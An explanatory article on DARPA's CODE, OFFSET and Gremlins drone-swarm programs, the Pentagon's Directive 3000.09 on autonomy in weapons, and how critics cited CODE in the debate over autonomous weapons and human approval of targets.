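# DARPA's Swarm Programs as Evidence in the Autonomous Weapons Debate

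## What were CODE, OFFSET and Gremlins, and what was the dispute about?

CODE, OFFSET and Gremlins were research programs on cooperating drones and robots. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, ran them between 2014 and 2021. CODE produced software that lets one person direct several unmanned aircraft working as a team. OFFSET gave small infantry units ways to direct a swarm, meaning many robots that coordinate with one another and take direction as a group. Gremlins developed small aircraft that a cargo plane could launch and retrieve in flight.

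The programs coincided with an international argument about autonomous weapons, which opponents call "killer robots". Critics cited the programs as signs that the United States was moving toward weapons that choose their own targets, while Pentagon officials described them as tools under human command. Critics relied mostly on CODE, because DARPA described its aircraft as finding and engaging targets. They cited OFFSET less often and Gremlins rarely.

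### The agency and the programs

The US government created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency commands no forces and has no laboratories. Its program managers pay companies and universities to try out an idea for a few years, usually ending with a demonstration. The Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps then decides whether to develop the result further, so DARPA rarely builds a finished weapon. A successful demonstration shows that a technology works under test conditions and that the agency thought it worth funding, but not whether a military service will adopt it or under what rules.

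DARPA began CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) in 2014. A denied environment is an area where an enemy jams communications or satellite navigation, or threatens aircraft that enter. According to *CODE*, DARPA's summary of the program, most military drones needed a pilot and a sensor operator at the controls throughout, with analysts supporting them over a data link. DARPA wanted software for existing aircraft that would let one mission commander direct every drone on a mission. It used the term "collaborative autonomy" for the aircraft's ability to share information and divide tasks with little human direction. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon developed competing versions, and Raytheon won the final phase. After flight tests that mixed real and simulated drones, DARPA closed the program in 2019 and passed the software to the Navy's aviation command.

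OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was meant for foot soldiers in cities, where tall buildings interrupt radio links and lines of sight. The launch announcement, DARPA's *OFFSET Envisions Swarm Capabilities for Small Urban Ground Units* (2016), set a goal of at least 100 tactics for groups of more than 100 air and ground robots. It listed firepower, protection and reconnaissance among the expected benefits. Work started in 2017. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN Technologies built the two systems for running a swarm, and smaller firms and universities contributed parts. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the last of six field experiments, at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, involved more than 300 robots. These were small commercial machines, including backpack-sized rovers.

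Gremlins began in 2015 and dealt with range and cost. Small drones are cheap, but they cannot fly far. DARPA wanted a large aircraft, such as a C-130 transport, to release a group of them beyond the reach of enemy air defenses and pull them back aboard in midair. Crews were then to ready them for another flight within a day. Four companies held contracts at the start. Dynetics, an Alabama firm, won the final phase, and its partner Kratos built the X-61A drone. In October 2021, near the program's end, a C-130 recovered an X-61A in flight for the first time.

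### Selecting a target and carrying out the attack

Much of the dispute depends on a distinction between selecting a target and carrying out the attack. Suppose a commander sends six armed drones into a valley to find and destroy a mobile missile launcher, while one supervisor watches from a distant base. The drones' sensors pick up a dozen vehicles, and automatic target recognition, which is software that identifies military objects in sensor data, labels one of them a launcher. The decision to attack that vehicle, whether a person or software makes it, is target selection. One drone then moves into position and fires a missile that steers itself onto the vehicle. This is the attack, which the Pentagon calls engagement.

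Machines have handled much of the engagement for decades, since a homing missile guides itself once a person has fired it. Letting machines select targets is newer and more contentious. Recognition is close to selection but distinct, because software can label a vehicle as a launcher while a person still decides whether to attack it. But if that person has five seconds and sees only the label, without a picture, their approval adds little to the software's output. Campaigners therefore ask for *meaningful human control* over decisions to use force. Many states have adopted the phrase but disagree about what it requires.

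The supervisor's role in the mission can take several forms. With a human *in the loop*, a drone that finds the launcher sends its data to the supervisor and fires only after the supervisor approves. With a human *on the loop*, the drone signals that it is about to strike and goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. If the drone gets no reply because the supervisor is busy or the radio fails, it holds its fire in the first case and strikes in the second.

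Under *supervisory control*, a person sets a goal for the group of drones, such as searching the whole valley by noon, and monitors progress. The drones divide the area among themselves and rearrange the search if the enemy shoots one down. The term doesn't specify who decides to fire. A supervisor of six drones might approve every shot, hold only a veto, or authorize the drones in advance to attack any launchers they find.

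DARPA's account of CODE allowed for more than one of these arrangements. It described drones that would recommend actions to a supervisor, "who would approve or disapprove such team actions". In the next sentence, the drones "find targets and engage them as appropriate under established rules of engagement", the orders that set when forces may fire. An official could rely on the first passage and a critic on the second without misquoting DARPA.

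The mission becomes harder if a second launcher, unknown when the drones took off, drives out of a tunnel. Military planners call this a pop-up target. If the radio works, the supervisor can look at the launcher and decide whether to attack. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the drones must either leave the launcher alone or decide for themselves whether to attack it. CODE's designers were preparing for this kind of interference.

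### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon had a written rule for weapons whose radio links were jammed before CODE, OFFSET or Gremlins began. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. That version remained in force until January 2023, so it covered all three programs from start to finish.

The directive's stated aim was to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to hit, rarer and less damaging. Such failures could have causes such as software errors and enemy jamming. The directive was never a ban. A few months earlier the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged the department to use autonomy more aggressively, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the directive came out.

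Two definitions carry most of the directive. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon* engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still be highly automated. Under the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the missile, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. As CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, observes, the test depends on the human's role in targeting and is independent of what the weapon is made of. The same six drones can therefore fall into either class:

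| What happens in the valley | Class of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone reports a launcher and waits for the supervisor's approval | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The supervisor picks out one particular launcher before takeoff; a drone finds its way there and strikes it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone picks a launcher and strikes it unless the supervisor steps in | Autonomous, with supervision | Yes |
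| The supervisor orders strikes on any launcher of a given model and takes no further part | Autonomous | Yes |

In the last row, a person chose what to attack, but that choice doesn't meet the requirement that the operator select an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. The 2023 text states that a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group.

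Both classes of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not say what level is appropriate, and it does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who studies the valley, judges that no civilians are there and releases the drones for one hour has exercised judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon's standard and the one campaigners want differ mainly over whether that is enough when nobody looks at the individual vehicle. In *State of AI* (2019), a report for the Dutch peace organization PAX, Slijper, Beck and Kayser objected that the directive did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". They also quoted a Pentagon spokesperson who pointed out that the directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop" and advised against saying that the department had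 set a requirement in those terms.

The directive also required a senior review for most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve each weapon before formal development and again before the military fielded it. Some weapons were exempt, chiefly human-supervised defenses that shoot down incoming missiles or aircraft when attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle each shot.

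Slijper and colleagues called the approval route a loophole, which is fair if one reads the directive as a prohibition with exceptions, but the review was the directive's central mechanism. They also wrote that the directive prohibits selecting humans as targets, which is too strong. The directive's wording on human targets limited the exemption for supervised defensive weapons. A weapon designed to select people on its own would have had to pass the senior review, but the directive did not rule out approval.

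The rule on lost communications applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If the link degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. In the valley, a drone could continue its attack on the launcher the supervisor had approved before the jamming started, but it could not turn to the one that came out of the tunnel. The rule was one of the conditions a semi-autonomous weapon had to meet to skip the senior review. A service that wanted drones to attack the second launcher while out of contact could still ask for approval, but only by submitting them as an autonomous weapon.

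A DARPA program could run its whole course without reaching the first approval the directive requires. That senior review comes before *formal development*, which, under the 2023 definition, begins only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. Tests and experiments do not count as fielding. The directive's general standard on human judgment did apply to the design and testing of any weapon, including work by defense agencies such as DARPA. But three senior officials would have had to rule on CODE's targeting only if a service had developed it further as an autonomous weapon.

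### The 2023 version and the text in force

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of the directive on January 25, 2023. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) quoted a Pentagon official who called it a clarification, not a major change. Much of the text supports that description. The definition of an autonomous weapon stayed substantially the same, although "operator" replaced "human operator". Scharre (2023), the former official who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, stressed in his commentary *NOTEWORTHY* that the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment had not changed, and that a change there would have been very significant.

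Other amendments had more effect. Several tightened the rules, while others loosened them. Weapons must now complete their attacks within a set area as well as a set time, and must break off or get further input from the operator if they cannot. Scharre reads this as preventing the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that can roam without bounds. A weapon with any autonomous mode needs the review, even if operators will mostly use it semi-autonomously. An approved weapon also needs the review after a substantial change to its algorithms, its targets or the setting where it will be used. Acquisition officials must also document why a weapon is exempt, which nobody had to do before.

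Some requirements became looser. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as intended, but must now "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. A supervised weapon may now defend an unmanned vehicle against equipment such as missiles or aircraft without senior approval, even if nobody nearby could switch it off by hand. Human Rights Watch (2023), a leading organization in the campaign for a treaty, welcomed the added design constraints and reviews but called some changes to definitions and terms problematic.

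The 2023 version drops the rule on lost communications, but the outcome for the drones in the valley is much the same as before. Drones that begin to choose new targets when the radio fails have an autonomous mode, and the new text requires the senior review for any weapon with such a mode unless another exemption covers it. The text no longer includes an explicit instruction to designers about jamming, the situation for which DARPA had built CODE.

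On June 5, 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. In late July Just Security, an online law and policy journal, still described the update as pending. On September 23 Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, discussed the senior review as a requirement still in force and mentioned revision only as a remedy that others favored. This evidence is indirect, and an update could have followed later in the autumn, but the January 2023 text is the latest public version and nothing public indicates that the Pentagon has replaced it.

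### The talks in Geneva

Governments began international discussions of lethal autonomous weapons soon after the first directive. They met in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2017 a formal group of governmental experts replaced the informal meetings of experts. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block treaty negotiations from starting.

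The participants did not share a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that they still do not. Their differences affect what each counts as a warning sign. Under the PAX definition, used by Slijper and colleagues, such a weapon can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. The Pentagon classes drones that strike unless a supervisor objects as autonomous, but under the PAX definition that depends on whether a veto amounts to meaningful control. The Pentagon classes drones that wait for a hurried approval as semi-autonomous, though a campaigner may see very little human control in them.

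One group of states wanted a binding treaty, and in 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the Geneva meetings begin negotiating one. According to Human Rights Watch, dozens of countries had shown interest by 2023 in a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and would regulate all others to keep them under such control.

The United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the states that resisted a new treaty. In April 2018 the US delegation called it "premature" to begin negotiating any legal or political instrument in 2019, because states did not yet share an understanding of the weapons' characteristics. It added that autonomy could help armed forces obey the law of war, for example by reducing the risk to civilians. The objection about timing allows for a later agreement, but the broader American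 argument, that existing law already covers these weapons and national reviews can enforce it, implies that no new treaty is needed.

Directive 3000.09 was useful to both sides. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy, and American diplomats could cite it as proof that a state can regulate itself. Supporters of a treaty could reply that a directive binds only the department that writes it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the whole document, as it did in 2023. Anyone who distrusted such a promise could instead judge American intentions by the programs the Pentagon funded, such as CODE. States have continued to argue over the terms of a possible agreement, with another session scheduled in Geneva for November 16–20, 2026 (Travers,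 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*).

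## Did CODE require a person to approve each target?

CODE's software could request a commander's approval for every strike, but DARPA published nothing that required it. DARPA consistently put one person in command of the mission but was less specific about what that person had to do once the drones found a target. In 2018 flight tests, drones running the software made simulated attacks on newly discovered targets in scenarios with jammed communications.

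### How DARPA described the commander's job

DARPA invited companies to bid for CODE in April 2014. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work* (2014), the agency planned to spend $54.3 million over three phases on teamwork among surveillance and attack drones. One of the four research areas was an interface through which a commander would set objectives, follow progress and give several drones "important inputs as necessary". That phrase could include approving strikes, or it could refer only to tasks such as redrawing a search area.

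In DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (January 2015), program manager Jean-Charles Ledé compared the drones to wolves that "hunt in coordinated packs with minimal communication". In the same sentence, he placed them "under the command of a single human mission supervisor", who could control six or more aircraft at once. The supervisor could approve or reject the team actions that the drones recommended, or send them to collect more data, for example on a vehicle that might not be a missile launcher.

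DARPA never defined a "team action" in this release or on its program page. It might be a strike or a decision to split up and search two valleys. If strikes counted as team actions, the supervisor had to approve them, at least while the radio worked. If they did not, whether a person had to approve each target depended on the "established rules of engagement" under which DARPA expected the drones to attack. Commanders set such rules for each operation, and could require a person to approve every shot or allow drones to attack any air-defense radar inside a marked area. DARPA therefore left the decision to the people who would later use the software.

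A DARPA notice to industry from the same month, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), counted cruise missiles and decoys as "unmanned aircraft", along with drones. DARPA complained that missiles could not adapt to a changing situation and that drones depended too closely on their operators, and it wanted CODE to help with both problems. The type of aircraft affects how practical it is for a person to approve each target, because a drone can circle while it waits for an answer and fly home if none comes, but a cruise missile only has fuel for a one-way trip.

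DARPA came closest to addressing approval directly in *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (June 2016), which describes a prototype interface that combined voice commands with a map. The commander circles a few drones on the screen, says "This is Group 1", circles part of the map and tells the group to search it. The software forms the group, divides the area among its members and reassigns the members' earlier jobs to the remaining drones. It then displays the new plan. "Depending on pre-set mission rules", it either carries out the plan immediately or waits for the commander's approval.

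Approval was therefore a setting, at least for plans like this one. DARPA's example was a search, and the agency did not say whether the setting also covered strikes. But in the same announcement, it listed engaging targets among the tasks a CODE team would perform.

DARPA's instructions to developers were more technical but no firmer about requiring human approval. *Army of None*, Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, quotes a requirement for a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset". The term probably refers to image chips, small pictures cropped around a possible target. The chipset was meant to let the commander "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre recognized this phrase as the standard in Directive 3000.09, which does not rule out autonomous weapons. The quoted wording required developers to give the commander a way to examine a target,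 but it did not require them to make the software wait for the commander's decision.

Military officers have sometimes thought the Pentagon's policy was stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that the policy required a person to authorize an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong". It would also be wrong to read the standard in CODE's specification as a promise that a person would approve each target.

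### The interface video and the pop-up video

DARPA also released videos of how CODE might work, and Scharre compared two of them. In the May 2016 video, which demonstrates the interface, a person clearly approves each attack. The operator gives orders such as "orbit here" or "follow this route" to four groups, named Aces, Badger, Cobra and Disco, each with two to four aircraft. The operator then draws a box on the map and tells Disco Group to find and destroy all antiaircraft artillery inside it.

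The drones plan the search themselves. When they find something, they send the operator a suggested label, and the operator clicks to confirm that it is, for example, an antiaircraft gun or a Scud ballistic missile. Confirming the label does not authorize an attack. A few seconds later, a tone indicates that Disco Group has prepared a strike plan. The software reports 90 percent confidence that the target is an SA-12 surface-to-air missile system. The operator sees a photograph and a diagram of the expected damage, with a hospital just outside the danger area, and clicks "Yes".

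The operator makes two decisions here: what the object is and whether to attack it. Under Directive 3000.09 this is a semi-autonomous weapon, despite how much the software does. The second decision gave the operator a chance to notice that Disco Group had proposed a target outside the literal wording of its order, since an SA-12 fires missiles and is not artillery. The operator still relied on the software for the confidence figure and the damage estimate. If the confidence figure was accurate, about one in ten targets with that score would be misidentified.

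The other video shows two teams of aircraft attacking a surface-to-air missile site that a person chose before launch. On the way, they steer around threats and share navigation and sensor data. When a "critical pop-up target" appears, Team A turns to attack it while Team B continues to the original site. A commander supervises all this, but Scharre does not describe the commander approving the new target.

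Scharre concludes that the commander is on the loop for the pop-up target. The attack on the original site remains semi-autonomous because a person selected that site. Team A starts the mission as part of a semi-autonomous weapon and becomes a supervised autonomous weapon when it changes course. The directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons would not have covered Team A, because it chose a new target on its way into enemy territory.

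The inference could be wrong because a short concept video can leave out a step. Scharre writes only that the scene "implies" a different relationship between person and machine. But the interface video includes two separate confirmations, so CODE's video makers could depict approval when they wanted to. The setting that DARPA described in June 2016 could also produce either version. With approval switched on, Team A would wait for a click before attacking, and with it off, Team A would attack unless the commander stopped it.

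### Sending a picture over a weak link

Jamming may slow a radio link without cutting it off, and DARPA planned for this. According to Scharre, DARPA specified that developers should count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997. That is far too slow for the high-definition video that military drones normally send to their crews.

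Approving a target takes much less data than watching it on video. Scharre estimates that a still picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes would be enough. It would look fuzzy, but even an untrained person could make out a truck or a military vehicle. Since a kilobyte is 8 kilobits, the transmission times are easy to work out:

- 10 kilobytes × 8 = 80 kilobits, and 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 seconds
- 20 kilobytes × 8 = 160 kilobits, and 160 ÷ 50 = 3.2 seconds

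The commander replies with only a yes or a no, which uses almost no bandwidth. A CODE team could therefore send a picture every two or three seconds and receive a decision on each target, even over a badly degraded link.

The calculated times hold only if pictures use the link's whole capacity. The drones would also have to report their positions and plans, and if that took half the capacity, each picture would need 3.2 to 6.4 seconds. Sending pictures of all dozen vehicles in the valley from the earlier example would take 19 to 38 seconds using the whole link. The drones could save time by sending only the picture of the vehicle their software had labeled a launcher, but the supervisor would then never see a launcher the software had missed. None of these delays is long compared with the time a careful person needs to study a picture, so a slow radio is a poor reason to remove the person.

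However, a snapshot contains less information than video. It can show a launcher beside a building, but not whether families have been going in and out for the past hour. Approving a target based on a snapshot may therefore fall short of meaningful human control.

The drones could also try to maintain the link. Graphics on DARPA's website showed relay drones passing messages from the team to a crewed aircraft outside the most dangerous area. Scharre notes that modern American fighters already carry radios that are hard to detect or intercept but have limited range and capacity. A team with such equipment might stay in touch where an ordinary drone would lose contact.

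### When the link fails completely

If the commander loses all contact with the drones, nobody can approve a new target or veto an attack. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact would revert to its last programmed mission (DARPA 2019). A CODE team was supposed to keep sharing information and respond to new targets and threats, which is possible because the drones may still be able to communicate with one another after losing their link to the commander. Bradford Tousley, who headed the DARPA office responsible for CODE, told Scharre that jamming a 1,000-mile link is very different from jamming the link between two missiles 300 meters apart.

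The 2012 directive limited semi-autonomous drones that lost communications to targets an operator had already selected. If the radio had failed after launch in DARPA's pop-up video, both teams could have continued toward the missile site, because a person had chosen it. But Team A could not have attacked the pop-up target unless the Pentagon had reviewed and approved the aircraft as an autonomous weapon.

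Disco Group is a harder case. Suppose the link fails after the operator orders the group to destroy all antiaircraft artillery in the box, but before the operator approves any strike. The order names only a type of weapon and an area. If the 2012 rule is read in light of the 2023 text, that does not count as selecting a target, so Disco Group could keep searching but would have to hold its fire.

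A team that obeyed the rule could still follow the new target, photograph it and send one drone back far enough to contact the commander. CODE was well suited to this, since DARPA listed passing critical information through the network among the services the aircraft could perform for one another. But a mobile launcher may fire or disappear before the drone gets an answer. Anyone who considers that delay unacceptable has a military reason to let the drones attack without approval.

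CODE's test team expected drones to act without a person for part of a mission. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017), co-written by CODE's flight test lead, James Sturim, describes the system used to test the software. The paper defines an autonomous system as one that must, at some point, work out a course of action and carry it out without human support. The system remains subordinate to a commander, who decides to deploy it, sets its goals and monitors it "when feasible". The paper says CODE was intended for missions in which communications were likely to fail and events would move too fast for a person.

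This definition covers autonomy in general and does not mention who selects targets. A drone could meet it by finding its own way around a missile battery. But the definition does not require the commander to approve individual actions. The commander's only duties under it are deployment, setting goals and monitoring, and monitoring depends on the radio.

### What happened in the flight tests

Lockheed Martin and Raytheon tested their versions of CODE on the RQ-23 Tigershark, a light propeller drone, at China Lake, California, in April and May 2017. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) reports that CODE controlled the aircraft's direction, altitude, speed and sensors, and that the flights exceeded their goals for getting the test infrastructure working. In Scheidt and colleagues' example of a test, a drone follows a route, avoids obstacles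 and circles points of interest near a simulated jammer, but does not attack anything. The flights helped DARPA choose between the two designs, but they provide little evidence about target approval.

The later tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona are more informative. The details below come from DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), DARPA's March 2019 announcement, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success*.

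| | 2018 test series | February 2019 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Three weeks of ground and flight tests | Four runs |
| Real aircraft | Up to six | Six RQ-23 Tigersharks |
| Simulated aircraft | Up to 24 | Up to 14 according to DARPA, 24 according to Johns Hopkins |
| What the drones lost | Communications and GPS, for extended periods | Communications and GPS |
| Commander's role | Set objectives and supervised at first; no live direction once communications failed | Supervised at first; no assistance once communications failed |
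| Targets | Planned and pop-up targets behind simulated air defenses | Virtual targets that could appear during the run |
| Attacks | Simulated attacks on planned and pop-up targets | DARPA reported completed objectives, without describing an attack |

The Johns Hopkins laboratory had built a system called the White Force Network to simulate jamming without jamming real radios. It ran partly on the ground and partly aboard each drone. As Scheidt and colleagues explain, the network intercepted messages to any drone that came too close to a simulated jammer, so CODE never received them. To imitate the loss of GPS, it gave CODE a position that drifted increasingly far from the true one. The autopilot still had the correct position, so the aircraft flew safely.

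The flights at China Lake tested how CODE's software behaves when it has no contact with its commander, but people on the ground could still control the aircraft, which might not be true in combat. A crew with a pilot and a sensor operator looked after the safety of the aircraft over a separate data link. If that link actually failed for longer than a set time, a switch disconnected CODE from the aircraft so that the crew could follow the usual procedures for regaining contact. This was a sensible precaution on a test range, but CODE was meant to keep working when contact was lost.

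The 2018 series is the strongest evidence that CODE could attack without a person's approval. A human commander gave the drones their objectives, and they then worked together to find and engage both planned and pop-up targets in scenarios without communications or GPS. DARPA wrote that when communications failed, the drones kept to the intent of the mission plan "without live human direction". The real drones were stand-ins for strike aircraft, and DARPA mentioned no live weapons, so the attacks were simulated.

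That account does not rule out human approval. DARPA did not report whether the commander approved individual targets while the radio still worked, or whether the drones attacked any particular pop-up target during a complete blackout. Contact might have returned long enough for the commander to decide. The commander might also have authorized attacks on certain types of target in advance, which would explain the word "live", but doing so would not have made the team semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rule. The most natural reading is that the software selected and engaged some simulated targets that no person had individually approved. DARPA needed no senior approval for such a test, since an experiment is neither formal development nor fielding.

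The 2019 demonstration provides less evidence on this question. DARPA emphasized that one operator could command several aircraft and that the aircraft continued toward their objectives when they lost communications. Its announcement refers to responding to targets, which could mean attacking them or only tracking them. The Tigersharks had about one-tenth the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. Engineers scaled the simulated threats to match, but a person supervising faster aircraft would have less time to judge each target.

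### Looking at a target from several angles

An attack without a person's approval depends on software that can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck. Scharre writes that automatic target recognition had historically been too unreliable for this. Objects look different from different directions, and trees, buildings or camouflage may hide their identifying features. DARPA's notice to industry suggested that a team of aircraft could improve identification by combining different types of sensor and "diverse observation angles". One of the CODE videos shows aircraft viewing a target from several directions and sharing what they see.

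Suppose that one drone's software mislabels a vehicle 10 percent of the time. Three drones look at the vehicle from different sides, and the team accepts the label that at least two of them give. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. This is almost three-quarters lower than the error rate of a single drone running the same software.

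The gain shrinks if the drones tend to make the same mistake. A good decoy may look like a launcher from every side, so three cameras would all misidentify it. Different sensors help, because a decoy that fools a camera may lack the heat of a real engine. Software can also fail in the same way on all three drones if its designers never trained it on a particular kind of civilian truck, and more angles would then raise confidence without improving accuracy.

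The Yuma tests are probably weak evidence of whether the method worked. For the phase after China Lake, Scheidt and colleagues planned to insert simulated targets into the drones' data after the recognition software had run. This spared engineers the difficult job of generating realistic sensor images in flight, but it also meant that CODE would receive a simulated launcher as an object already detected and identified. If the Yuma team did the same, a successful attack on a virtual target showed that the drones could plan together and allocate the job, but not that they could recognize a real launcher among trucks.

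Better target recognition could support either human approval of each target or attacks without it. Three pictures of 10 to 20 kilobytes each would take between 4.8 and 9.6 seconds to reach a supervisor over CODE's minimum link, and they would give that person a much better basis for a decision than one fuzzy picture. A military service might also conclude from the same three views that it no longer needed the supervisor's approval. Scharre expected that if CODE succeeded, the Pentagon would have to consider whether to authorize autonomous weapons.

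Approval by a person does not guarantee accuracy either. TRACE, another DARPA program, aimed to improve the recognition of targets in radar images. Scharre quotes the program's description, which called the false-alarm rate "unacceptably high" for both people and machines. But identifying an object is only part of deciding to attack it. Three drones may all correctly identify a vehicle as a launcher but be unable to judge whether destroying it is worth the danger to a hospital next door.

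### Which human roles were required and which were optional

DARPA required a human commander for the mission. In every account of CODE, a person gives the drones their objectives, and the drones never start a mission on their own. Developers also had to provide a display that let one person follow and redirect the team, and pictures good enough for that person to judge a target. These requirements made it possible for a commander to approve each attack, but did not guarantee that the commander would be asked to.

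The commander could approve every strike, as in the interface video, or supervise with the power to intervene, as the pop-up video suggests. The 2018 tests indicate that the aircraft could also finish an attack without any contact with the commander. A defender of CODE could fairly say that the software supported human approval over very poor radio links, but nothing in DARPA's published descriptions shows that it required approval for each target.

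Whoever used the software next would choose among these options. Scott Wierzbanowski, DARPA's program manager at the time of the 2019 demonstration, said the military services would use what the agency had built and "add on what they need". Ledé, by then an adviser at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told DARPA that CODE worked through "plays", or prepared team tactics, which users could create fairly easily for new missions. He also said the software could move between crewed aircraft, drones and ground vehicles. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020) reports that in October 2020 the company installed a government-supplied copy on its jet-powered Avenger drone for a flight supporting air-to-air targeting missions.

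A service could write a play that makes the drones wait for a person's approval before every attack, even if the radio is dead and the target is about to escape. Drones with only such plays installed would be semi-autonomous weapons. If the service added a play that let them attack a new target without approval, the same aircraft would be autonomous weapons, and the service would have to submit them for senior review.

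## How did critics use the programs as evidence of a drift toward autonomous weapons?

Critics cited CODE as evidence that the Pentagon was already paying for technology that autonomous weapons would need. Some inferred the military's plans from its machines' capabilities. Others expected each gain in autonomy to make the next one easier, or expected competition with Russia and China to remove people from decisions they still controlled. CODE lends some support to worries about gradual change and competition, but it does not show that the Pentagon had decided to field weapons that choose their own targets.

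The campaign for a ban did not depend on these programs. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, a year before DARPA invited bids for CODE. That February, Human Rights Watch had sent Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, a letter asking him to support it. Russell recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that the letter warned that robots might attack children playing with toy guns and would lack the compassion that can restrain a soldier. Those objections apply to any weapon that selects its own targets, whoever builds it.

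Critics could cite CODE as an American program with a budget and a schedule. The Campaign's website later hosted the PAX report by Slijper and colleagues, which discusses both CODE and OFFSET. Defense One (2015) predicted in January of that year that drones able to find and engage targets together would "ring alarm bells" among supporters of a ban, although it added that more autonomous drones might be safer. Russell published such a criticism four months later.

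### Russell's comment in *Nature*

Russell coauthored the leading textbook on artificial intelligence, so his view carried weight outside the campaign. In the journal *Nature* in May 2015, he wrote that two DARPA programs, CODE and Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA), "foreshadow planned uses" of lethal autonomous weapons. FLA developed software for small drones to fly quickly through buildings without a pilot. DARPA did not announce Gremlins until that August, and OFFSET followed in late 2016, which helps explain why CODE became the critics' main example.

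Russell's word "foreshadow" is cautious, but his phrase "planned uses" implies that someone intended to use such weapons. City A.M.'s *Humans will be at the mercy of US killer robots* was less cautious, reporting that the US military was "working on two LAWS projects" (lethal autonomous weapons systems). Russell had described the programs as pointing toward such weapons, but the newspaper presented them as projects to build them.

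Russell attributed to DARPA the statement that CODE's aircraft would carry out "all steps of a strike mission – find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". The quoted words do not appear in DARPA's January 2015 announcement, its program page, its notice to industry or the CODE entry in its February 2015 budget request. The most likely source is the April 2014 solicitation, the formal call for bids, because the notice to industry referred readers to it for more information.

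The six verbs are the US military's standard sequence for an attack, often called the kill chain. "Fix" means to pinpoint the target's location, and "assess" means to check the damage afterward. "Target" matters most for this dispute because in American doctrine it includes choosing a weapon, weighing the likely damage and obtaining approval to attack. The phrase Russell quoted could describe aircraft that complete this step by themselves, which would be autonomous weapons, or a team of drones that completes it together with a commander, as in DARPA's interface video.

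Russell had better evidence for treating CODE as a program about attack. DARPA's program page described plans to develop concepts for "CODE-enabled strike missions". In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015), DARPA told Congress that CODE would spread tasks among small aircraft and increase their autonomy. The tasks included "kinetic, and non-kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks, such as missile strikes, and other kinds, such as jamming. DARPA also hoped to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. It planned to fund both "autonomous tactics" for the drones and a "supervisory interface" for their commander that year.

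### Jamming and the missing commander

Russell also wrote that CODE's aircraft would operate where enemy jamming made contact with a human commander impossible, presenting the worst case as the normal one. By May 2015, DARPA had described less drastic conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics, summarizing the 2014 solicitation, reported that DARPA wanted CODE's software architecture to help commanders keep "situational awareness and control" of the drones during jamming. In January 2015, DARPA said it expected "bandwidth limitations and communications disruptions", and the budget request mentioned designs for very little communication. A commander can still approve targets over a very weak link, since a small picture takes only a few seconds to send.

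After Russell's comment appeared, DARPA (2016) still described aircraft that would coordinate their communications "among team members and with the commander". But the flight tests that DARPA (2018) described also covered the situation Russell had in mind, in which the drones had no contact with their commander.

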